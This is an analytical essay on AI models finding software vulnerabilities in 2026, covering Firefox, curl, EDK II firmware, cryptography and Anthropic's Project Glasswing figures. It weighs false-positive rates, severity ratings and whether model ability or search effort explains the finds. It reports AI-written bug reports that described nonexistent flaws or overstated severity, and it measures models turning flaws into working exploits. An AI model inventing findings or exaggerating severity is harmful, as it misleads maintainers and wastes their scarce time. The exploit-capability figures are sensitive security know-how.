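The flaws had been in PHP for decades, but people may not have missed them completely. Sabin writes that the case proves AI can find critical flaws that "humans missed for decades". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes the starting point as a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers. Both ages could be right if the code was decades old and developers had known about a problem in it for two years, which would fit a report that one of PHP's core developers noticed the underlying weakness in 2024.

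If so, the developers knew that something was wrong but not how much an attacker could do with it, which was hard to see. Researchers at Wiz, whom Sabin quotes, said that demonstrating an attack took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers took two weeks, with the help of AI, to turn the known bug into working attacks. For at least one of the flaws, then, the model's contribution may have been to show that a known bug was dangerous. Developers of large programs know about many bugs that look harmless, and they usually start by fixing the ones that seem urgent.

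### Firmware that had lost its maintainer

Firmware is the first software to run when a computer is switched on. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) concerns EDK II, the open-source code that most server firmware is built on. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, was in a driver that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, as companies often do when setting up many servers at once.

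While the machine is starting, the driver can receive error messages from the network, which it copies into a fixed-size buffer. It miscalculated the length of the copy, so an oversized message overflowed the buffer. An attacker who could reach the machine at that moment could stop it from starting. One who also knew its firmware version could run code before the operating system loaded. TianoCore, which maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 when it published the details on 22 October.

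The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) first gave the flaw's age as 16 years, counting from November 2010, when developers carried the code over to IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Google and Anthropic then traced the incorrect calculation in the code to April 2008.

*Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had targeted it. There is independent evidence that specialists had searched nearby code. In January 2024, the security firm Quarkslab published nine other flaws in the same package, all in its IPv6 code, and explained in detail how a machine boots over an IPv6 network.

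This is still weaker evidence than it sounds. A fuzzing project can target a package without reaching every function in it, as Mozilla's did. A harness that imitates a successful start might never send an error message, because a successful start doesn't include any. The package also had no designated maintainer after mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore put it at the top of its list of unmaintained packages needing attention. One earlier search had already found nine flaws in the package, which was a reason to expect more.

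Google and Anthropic found the flaw independently before TianoCore made it public. Google's engineers found it in May with a system built on the company's Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible findings, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer reads the report. Anthropic found the flaw in early September with an unreleased research model that had only the source code, without crash reports or testing tools.

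The flaw went 18 years without a known report, and then two different systems found it within about four months. It had probably become fairly easy for such systems to find. Both companies may also have chosen the package because of its recent history, just as earlier flaws in encryption software led Neel Mehta to read OpenSSL in 2014. That would explain why they looked there at about the same time, but not why the earlier auditors missed the mistake.

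### When the flaw is in the mathematics

Mythos Preview also found flaws in some of the world's most popular cryptography libraries. Some of these flaws would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. According to Carlini and colleagues, all the flaws came from oversights in implementing the algorithms. Programmers could therefore fix them without changing the algorithms.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that models had also found weaknesses in algorithms themselves. Each company had separately made such a discovery while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are mathematical and affect some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies told the US government before the public and have not named the algorithms or explained their methods.

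A cryptographic algorithm is a published procedure, for example for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Mathematicians can rarely prove that such a procedure is secure, so they publish it, other experts try to break it, and confidence grows as the years pass without a successful attack. This is the "many eyes" argument again, but with much better reviewers than most code gets, because they are specialists who are looking for a weakness and can build a reputation by finding one.

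None of the usual ways of testing code would reveal a flaw in the algorithm itself. If a test encrypted a sample message and compared the result with the published answer, a correct program would pass. A fuzzer would not trigger a crash. Even a mathematical proof that the program follows the algorithm exactly would only confirm that the program has the same weakness. The usual remedy is to replace the algorithm in every program and device that uses it, which can take years.

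Replacements already exist for many uses. The US government has approved newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect these algorithms. Both companies plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027. They also say the public faces no immediate threat. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed and confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms in current use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online banking relies on.

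The British confirmation makes it hard to dismiss the announcement as publicity. But until the companies name the algorithms, outsiders can't tell how long experts had studied them, how much easier the weaknesses make an attack, or how much of the work the models did without human help.

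## How many of the reported flaws are real and serious?

A report can describe a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. In two batches of AI-written reports that developers checked in 2026, more than 90% described real bugs, but only 20% in one batch and 11% in the other described vulnerabilities.

### What a sanitizer can confirm

Reports of memory errors are the easiest to check, because AddressSanitizer can confirm them. In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 C++ files in Firefox for vulnerabilities. While Anthropic was checking and submitting the first vulnerability by hand, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to submit all its findings in bulk, including crashes that might be unrelated to security.

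Anthropic sent 112 reports, and Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 were true positives. By the formula used earlier for clean fuzzing runs, the true error rate could still be up to about 2.6%. But according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla issued only 22 CVEs for these reports, 14 of them for high-severity flaws. The other 90 or so were ordinary bugs. AddressSanitizer can confirm that a program misused memory, but not that an attacker could gain anything from it.

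Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect check doesn't work for logic flaws, because whether something is a flaw can depend on what the developers intended. When Mythos Preview scanned curl in May 2026, three of the five vulnerabilities it labeled "confirmed" were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

Another Anthropic scan in November claimed 45 vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the claims pointed to real problems, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities. One of the four claims that didn't point to a real problem had the rule backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability described in the claim.

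Companies searching their own software report mixed results. The security company Palo Alto Networks had a false-positive rate of about 30% across its products, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. The rate fell as the company gave the models more information about the software. Axios does not say how many reports the 30% is based on, so it is hard to compare with the Firefox result. Cisco warned that models' claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless". Telling models to make each claim checkable and then check it worked better for Cisco than telling them to be careful.

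### Reports of flaws that did not exist

In 2024 and 2025, many AI-written reports described flaws that did not exist. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) show one that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugger session for a crash that never happened. Stenberg calls such reports "AI slop".

Invalid reports took more work to reject than to produce. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of the year's submissions to curl were AI slop and that only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours apiece. At that rate, curl spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for every genuine vulnerability. Some members of the security team had only about three hours a week for curl.

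curl had paid rewards for vulnerabilities since 2019. By July 2025 this bug bounty had paid out more than $90,000 for 81 real flaws, but it also gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced. Stenberg considered charging a fee for each report, refundable if the report was good, but thought this would be hostile for an open project. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026. Stenberg had doubted that this would be enough, because many of the reporters seemed to believe they were helping.

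The invented reports stopped, but the total number of reports rose. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the change to March. By 18 April curl was receiving a report every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*. In the autumn Stenberg wrote that slop reports had been "practically gone" since spring, although AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months.

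Ending the bounty probably discouraged some careless reporters, but better models seem to explain more of the change. The number of good reports rose sharply, though removing the reward should have reduced it. Stenberg also says many other open-source projects noticed the same shift, and they can't all have ended bounties that month.

Not every project has had the same relief. Zorz (*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which slop affected large projects most and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as slop. Stenberg complains that many people use the word for any AI-written report, even a correct one.

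### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 patches

The most detailed figures come from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026. In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, but outsiders can check few of these. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a count for each stage of the process. The May figures below come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and cover only flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), cover all severities and include other Claude models.

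| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) | not given |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

The first bottleneck is checking the candidate flaws. Six outside security firms do most of this by reproducing each flaw, judging its severity and writing a report. By May, people had checked 28% of the candidates that the model rated as serious. By November, they had checked 17% of all candidates.

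Nobody knows how many of the unchecked candidates are real. In May, Anthropic multiplied 6,202 by 62.4% and predicted nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This assumes that the unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones. If the firms received the most promising candidates first, the true number is lower. The 94.2% includes duplicates of known bugs and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the code isn't normally reachable.

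Anthropic avoids some of the delay by sending reports straight to maintainers, sometimes at their request. Of the 5,087 findings it had reported by November, 3,225 had gone out without an outside check. Maintainers then have to do the checking that paid specialists would otherwise do. Some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

The second bottleneck is fixing the flaws. On 22 May, the same dashboard listed 1,596 reported flaws of all severities and 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 23 weeks, maintainers patched another 532, or about 23 a week. At that rate, they would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if no new reports arrived. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic may miss patches that some projects release without announcing them, and some of the 4,458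 flaws will turn out not to need a fix.

Writing the fix is often the quickest part of handling a report. According to Stenberg's slides, understanding and assessing a report takes hours to days, and good reports take longer than bad ones. The maintainers must also determine when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter. One report every 20 hours is more than eight a week, or 13 to 100 hours of weekly work for a team of seven, even if each report takes only as much effort as in 2025. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) describes spending almost every working day on the reports and worrying about the other maintainers' health.

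In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, argues that maintainers once owed outside reporters a quick answer because the reporters offered scarce knowledge. Now maintainers can get a similar list of possible flaws by running a model themselves, and they lack the time to work out which are real. Valsorda thinks attackers probably have the same problem. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can ignore the rest, while a maintainer who skips an item may leave users exposed.

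One remedy is to do more of the checking before sending a report. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Who decides what is serious?

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports, and were within one level of it in 98%. By November the comparison covered 1,868 findings, and the ratings matched exactly in 88%.

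| Claude's rating | Findings | Firms agreed | Firms rated it lower | Firms rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 | 132 | none possible |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 | 35 | 14 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 | 2 | 35 |
| Low | 34 | 27 | none possible | 7 |

The 88% agreement is less impressive given that the firms rated 1,222 of the 1,868 findings "high". Rating every finding "high" would have matched the firms 65% of the time. Agreement was lowest on Claude's "critical" ratings, of which the firms accepted only 56%.

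The comparison also leaves out many of the model's mistakes. It covers only findings that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, and Anthropic prioritizes serious ones, so findings that a firm downgraded were less likely to be included. In May, when the figures covered everything the firms had checked, 69% of the real flaws that Claude had rated high or critical kept one of those ratings. In the November comparison, the share was 96%.

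Maintainers rate fewer of the flaws as serious than the firms do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings of the same findings by Claude and the maintainers. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, but they also have an incentive to rate flaws as minor, because that makes their project look better. Anthropic says the ratings differ because many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not see.

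Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, also doubts Anthropic's true-positive rate, because Anthropic's public list then showed 245 withdrawn findings and only 202 fixed ones. That argument is weaker, because not all of the 245 were false. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawn entry may have duplicated a known issue or moved to a new entry after an edit. But duplicates did inflate the totals, and three of the totals fell in November after Anthropic removed some duplicates.

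In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (June 2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws, including critical ones in OpenSSL and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP. Outsiders still can't examine most of the flaws because Anthropic withholds the details until maintainers have had time to respond.

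### Why a count says little about danger

Projects rate severity on different scales. Many organisations use CVSS, a standard formula that gives each flaw a score out of 10. curl's developers don't trust it and instead choose one of four words, from "low" to "critical". They have also begun to raise the standard for "low", so a report that received a CVE number in the spring might have counted as an ordinary bug in November. They can't dismiss every minor flaw, because the CVE system allows appeals and another body could issue the number anyway.

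Many of the new reports concern situations that users are unlikely to encounter. Stenberg describes models that combine curl's options in "crazy" sequences until something unexpected happens. Some of these combinations would fail every time, so any programmer who tried one would notice immediately. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people can help assess them. This gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before the fix is released, but Stenberg considers that acceptable for flaws that aren't terrible.

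Even curl's worst flaw in years would be hard to exploit. CVE-2026-92392 is a use-after-free that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. The user would have to upload about 135 kilobytes to that server, and the attacker would need to know the computer's processor type. The program would also have to reserve blocks of memory in a particular order, which differs between versions of Linux. The attacker would then have about 23 bytes to work with. Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely than a successful attack, but curl still released the fix two weeks early.

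An Anthropic researcher found that flaw, reported in September, with the same scanning service that produced the 45 claims in November. None of the 45 rated higher than "low" after curl's maintainers reviewed them, so the September flaw was more serious than any of them.

A count of flaws can also make software look more dangerous than it is when other defences block attacks. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found several memory errors in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but could not turn any of them into a working attack, even after several thousand scans. It did better when it started as a user already logged in to the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control, using one to learn where the kernel kept its data and another to change that data. Some flaws in such a chain might look minor when rated separately,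 and a maintainer short of time could reasonably leave them for later.

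## Do stronger models find more, or does more searching explain the finds?

When a new model finds hundreds of old flaws, it may be better at finding flaws than whatever searched the code before. Somebody may also have put far more effort into the search, or the code may have been so neglected that any careful search would have found many. The difference matters to a maintainer with a limited budget, because ability is a reason to pay for the newest model, effort is a reason to run a cheaper model more often, and neglect is a reason to start with files that nobody has opened in years.

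Researchers would measure the effect of ability by running two models on the same code with the same budget, and the effect of effort by running one model with different budgets. If a weak tool finds the flaw as soon as someone runs it on the right code, the flaw probably went unnoticed because that code had been neglected.

Running a weaker model more times can partly make up for its lower ability. Suppose a strong model has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw in one run, and a weak model has a 1% chance. By the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the strong model needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of finding it, and the weak one needs 299. If the weak model costs a twentieth as much per run, it is the cheaper choice. More runs are useless only if the weak model has no chance of finding the flaw, which a few failed runs can't prove.

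### One run at each of 7,000 entry points

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic. They took about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with roughly 7,000 entry points (the places where a harness passes input to the code), and ran each model once at each entry point. They graded the worst crash from each run, from tier 1 for a basic crash to tier 5 for complete control over what the program does next.

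Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5.

All three models searched the same code with the same number of runs, so neglect can't explain the gap, and ability is the best explanation. The size of the advantage depends on the tier. At the two lowest tiers, Mythos Preview produced 2.2 to 2.4 times as many crashes as either older model. If all the entry points were equally hard, two or three runs of Opus 4.6 at each would have produced as many. But some are surely harder than others, so a second run might mostly have repeated the crashes from the first. At tier 5, Mythos Preview had ten results and the older models had none.

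Anthropic later narrowed the test to about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all with inputs already known to crash them. The table combines the results from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is a report that a developer publishes on a model's testing. The last column comes from a different test. Each model received crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and had 250 tries at turning them into a working attack, with some of the browser's defences removed.

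| Model | Found a flaw | Full control, number of entry points | Working Firefox attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 | 8.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 | 70.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

Mythos Preview found a flaw about twice as often as Opus 4.8, a lead similar to the one it had over Opus 4.6 in the larger test. The later models hardly improved on Mythos Preview's rate, and the small differences among them could be chance. They did get better at building attacks, except for Opus 5, which found flaws as often as the Mythos models but exploited them less.

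The choice of entry points may exaggerate the first jump. If many of the known crashing inputs came from Mythos Preview's own earlier runs, the test would favour it over Opus 4.8. Outsiders can't check this because the test is private.

The gain doesn't seem to depend on special training. Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5, a general-purpose model, specifically for security tasks, and thinks the model's skill at them probably reflects general improvement. Carlini and colleagues say much the same of Mythos Preview.

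### Firefox: from 22 flaws to 271

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search in which Anthropic found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6. The search began with the browser's JavaScript engine, which is easy to study separately from the rest of the code. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 more vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found.

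That is a twelvefold increase, compared with little more than a doubling in Anthropic's test of 7,000 entry points. The two ratios measure different things, but the gap between them is a reason to ask what else had changed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes several changes:

- Mozilla ran the second search itself, with a new system built on its existing fuzzing equipment. Many agents worked at once on separate virtual machines, each on its own file.
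- Firefox's engineers helped to decide where to look, and they adjusted the system as the first reports came in.
- Mozilla had already tried the system with Opus 4.6, looking for ways to escape the restricted process that handles web pages. Even that older model found many unknown vulnerabilities.
- More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and the count of 271 covers flaws that somebody had fixed.

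Each of the first 22 flaws had its own CVE number, but Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself under shared numbers. Three CVE numbers cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, including the 271, so counting CVEs would show a fall from 22 to three.

The bugs in the larger set don't seem trivial. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 (66%) as high severity, almost the same share as in the first search (14 of 22, or 64%). Mozilla gives that rating to certain kinds of memory error without checking whether an attack would work.

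Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 that were fixed in a single release, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found another 111. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models in the same system, and a third came from fuzzing and other methods. In total, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs and the other models found about 37.

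The eight-to-one ratio may not reflect ability alone, even though both groups used the same system, because Mozilla does not say how many runs each model had. Once it had Mythos Preview, it had little reason to give the older models an equal share. To separate the effect of a stronger model from that of more searching, Mozilla would have to run Opus 4.6 through the finished system, on the same version of Firefox and with the same budget.

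Mozilla's engineers credit both better models and better techniques. They say that switching to a newer model improved every stage at once: finding a possible bug, building a test that triggers it and explaining its effects. They saw this happen within one system, so their opinion is better evidence about the models' ability than the jump from 22 to 271.

Neglect is a weaker explanation for Firefox's bugs than it might be for other software's, because fuzzers, an internal attack team and outside researchers have tested the browser for years. Still, Mozilla admits that some parts of the browser are harder to fuzz than others, and that few people can find the remaining bugs by reading the code. Triggering one of the bugs that fuzzers had missed for years required a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit number. Triggering FFmpeg's flaw similarly required an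 extreme number of slices.

Mozilla also says that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen. That may well be true, but Mozilla made this judgement after seeing the bugs, and a bug often looks easy to find once a report explains it. The claim also leaves out the time required. If an expert needed a month for each of the 271 bugs, finding them all would take that expert more than 22 years. A model that matches such an expert and can run in hundreds of copies provides both more ability and more searching, which is partly why it is so hard to tell from the Firefox figures how much each contributed.

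### How much did the extra money find?

The same problem affects industry-wide figures. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, counts high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview's release.

But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. It therefore considers Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws on a fixed budget unclear. It suspects that the main gains were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws matter, which both save people time.

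Epoch AI is much more confident about exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It combined about fifteen security tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (plausibly three to 13), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Early results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which is partly why some people had thought the two models were equal. Mozilla also used an early version to find its 271 flaws.

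A large rise in spending on searches should produce a spike in finds even if the models are no better than before. Few organisations had spent much on searching their code with a capable agent before 2026, so their first serious search would probably have found many flaws with any good model. Böhme and Falk found that a fuzzer needs twice as many machines for each small increase in finds, but their fuzzers had already found the easy flaws.

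Spending doesn't fully explain the finds, though. In Anthropic's private test, Mythos Preview found about twice as many flaws as the older models with the same number of runs. Epoch AI calls the test perhaps the closest thing to a proper measure of discovery, although it also measures exploitation.

### When someone points to the faulty function

AISLE, the start-up that reported the 12 OpenSSL flaws, has argued that the model matters less than the system around it. AISLE sells such a system, so it has a commercial reason to play down a rival's model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how AISLE extracted the functions containing the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws that Anthropic had published, and showed those functions to eight small or cheap models. Each model answered once, without tools.

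All eight models recognised the FreeBSD overflow. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole chain of errors, another model got part of it, and a third rated the code "robust to such scenarios".

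Fort argues that a good system can choose small pieces of code and run cheap models on all of them, while using an expensive model means guessing where to look. Price also affects Anthropic's comparison, because Mythos Preview costs several times as much to use as Opus 4.6. The money for one Mythos Preview run at each of the 7,000 entry points could have paid for several Opus 4.6 runs at each.

AISLE's first result has a weakness, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would also flag the FreeBSD flaw. After publication, someone gave one of the small models the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. AISLE then showed the repaired code to six of the models three times each, and only 6 of the 18 answers correctly called it safe. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right about both the flawed and repaired versions every time.

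False alarms matter more as the search widens. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a cheap model catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would produce about 510 reports, and only ten would be correct. Fort accepts that models need a system to filter their reports, and says building one is the hard part.

The tests also gave the models a lot of help. For the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE suggested that they consider what happens when the numbers wrap around, which is the hardest step in finding the flaw. Fort acknowledges that the scores are an upper limit on how well the models would do if they searched a whole code base.

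The models did not rank in the same order on every task. GPT-OSS-120b did best on OpenBSD but failed an easy exercise that required following a value through a short Java list. A smaller model from the same family passed that exercise.

### Searching a whole file

Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, tested models with less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). For each of the two flaws, it gave five models the entire file containing the flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight tries per file, and none of the 80 attempts gave a fully correct account of the flaw. When Semgrep repeated the test with only the faulty function, most of the models did much better.

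A second security firm, Vidoc Security, got better results by changing the method. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a model divided each file into pieces and a separate agent examined each piece. The agents could read other files to check a suspicion. The model divided the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces. No file cost more than $30 to search.

The table covers the two models that both firms tested. For Semgrep, it counts attempts that named the right function as the main finding and explained at least part of the flaw. For Vidoc, it counts only attempts that identified the same underlying error that Anthropic did.

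| Method | OpenBSD, Opus 4.6 | OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 | FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once (Semgrep) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Faulty function only (Semgrep) | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| File divided into pieces (Vidoc) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Semgrep's result supports the reply to AISLE that recognising a flaw in a function someone has pointed out is far easier than finding it. Semgrep compares AISLE's test to vendors rushing to show that their tools could find Heartbleed after it was announced.

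Opus 4.6 might still have found the OpenBSD flaw with more attempts. Its eight failures in the whole-file test are consistent with a success rate as high as 31%, and Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. Semgrep did not run the same test on Mythos Preview, so it is unknown whether that model would have done better with the same prompt.

Vidoc's result shows how much the search method matters. Opus 4.6 failed in all eight runs where it received the whole OpenBSD file at once, but succeeded in all three of Vidoc's runs, where it searched the file in pieces. If the method made no difference, all three successes would fall in Vidoc's runs by chance only once in 165 times. Part of the improvement came from more effort, since each of Vidoc's runs used a separate agent for every piece.

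Even with the better method, GPT-5.4 missed the OpenBSD flaw all three times, so the model's ability still mattered. In Semgrep's test, GPT-5.4 had noticed the missing check in the faulty function but never the integer overflow that makes the flaw possible. Opus 4.6 noticed the overflow in one of eight tries.

Vidoc had an advantage over a real search because it chose files that it knew contained a flaw. Anthropic's agents had to search many files without knowing which ones contained flaws. Vidoc also doesn't say how many false reports came from the other pieces.

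### Which explanation fits which flaw?

Neglect best explains why the FreeBSD flaw went unnoticed. Tiny models recognised it when shown the right function, and both of Vidoc's models found it every time. Its discovery is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview has unusual ability. The same is probably true of the firmware flaw in EDK II, which two different systems found independently.

Most of the small models missed the OpenBSD flaw even with a hint, so finding it took more ability. But Opus 4.6, which was available before Mythos Preview, was able to find it when it searched thoroughly. Someone could probably have found the flaw first with the older model, if they had known how to organise a patient search and had been willing to check the false reports.

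The FFmpeg flaw is a better candidate for a flaw that only a stronger model finds. In Vidoc's test, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found suspicious code in the right area but did not identify the error. But each model had only three runs, and three failures don't rule out a success rate as high as 60%.

The clearest evidence that a model's ability matters comes from building attacks. Carlini and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Both models started from known flaws, so neither neglected code nor a longer search can explain the difference.

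AISLE's own finds support method and effort as the explanation. It reported the OpenSSL flaws before Mythos Preview was announced, and Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits it with six of 18 curl vulnerabilities disclosed around June. Fort says AISLE uses models from several companies and that Anthropic's were not consistently the best for its work. A well-designed search with ordinary models could therefore find flaws in some of the most carefully checked code.

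## Are the flaws running out?

If well-run searches with ordinary models still find flaws in carefully checked code, many more may remain, or searchers may be working through a backlog that will soon be gone. Mozilla took the second view in April 2026 when it announced the 271 Firefox fixes, arguing that defects are finite and that developers can now find them all. The other view is that each new kind of searcher can find flaws that earlier ones could not, so a program usually still has flaws after one searcher stops finding them.

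Mozilla must be right in one sense, because a program that nobody changes has a fixed number of vulnerabilities, as long as the definition of a vulnerability doesn't change either. But developers change most programs daily, so in practice the number falls only if they fix flaws faster than they add them.

Both views predict a sudden rise in finds, so a rise doesn't settle which is right. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a year and each lasts seven years on average before someone finds it. The code then holds about 70 at any time, and people find ten a year. If a new tool finds flaws five times as fast, it will find about 39 in the first year, 24 in the second and 17 in the third, and the number left will settle at about 14. If the tool also recognises flaws that nobody could find before, the code held more than 70 to begin with, and the finds will stay high for longer.

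curl is a good test because its maintainers publish every confirmed vulnerability, along with its severity, who found it and which versions it affects.

### Six searches of one program

| When | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Outside audit, several hundred hours | 2 CVEs |
| Eight to ten months before May 2026 | AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI | 200 to 300 bug fixes, perhaps a dozen or more for vulnerabilities |
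| 6 May 2026 | Scan with Mythos Preview | 5 claimed vulnerabilities, 1 confirmed (low severity) |
| September 2026 | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 1 high-severity vulnerability |
| Year to October 2026 | AISLE's audit | 35 published vulnerabilities |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 5 confirmed (all low severity) |

Some of AISLE's finds appear in two rows. The table also leaves out dozens of people who searched on their own. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 flaws, including the high-severity flaw from September. By November 2026, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year.

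By mid-October, curl had published 69 vulnerabilities in 2026, although its yearly count had been falling since 2022. Its list shows 21 in 2022, 18 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. The project numbers its vulnerabilities in order, which implies nine in 2025. At the end of that year, a maintainer could reasonably have thought that curl was running out of them.

### How many were there all along?

Some of the 69 could be mistakes in newly written code. curl gives the first and last affected versions for each vulnerability, which helps separate new flaws from old ones. curl's *CVE-2026-10536*, for example, lists versions 7.88.0 to 8.20.0. Anyone can use these ranges to count the flaws in an old release that nobody knew about at the time.

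curl 8.8.0 came out in May 2024, and the project's table of releases now lists 57 vulnerabilities in it. The project had published eight of them by February 2025. It published six more vulnerabilities during the rest of 2025, and between one and six of those were in 8.8.0. The remaining 43 to 48 were published in 2026 and make up about two-thirds of that year's 69.

Many of these flaws were introduced long before 2024. curl's data file for version 8.8.0 lists the version that introduced each flaw. Of the 32 most recently published, 29 were introduced before version 8.0.0, which came out in March 2023, and 17 were more than ten years old. curl's earlier record would predict a similar number. If flaws disappear at a steady rate and half are gone after seven years, about 15 of 32 that have lasted two years should last ten. If searchers had already found nearly all the old flaws, the new finds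 should have been younger.

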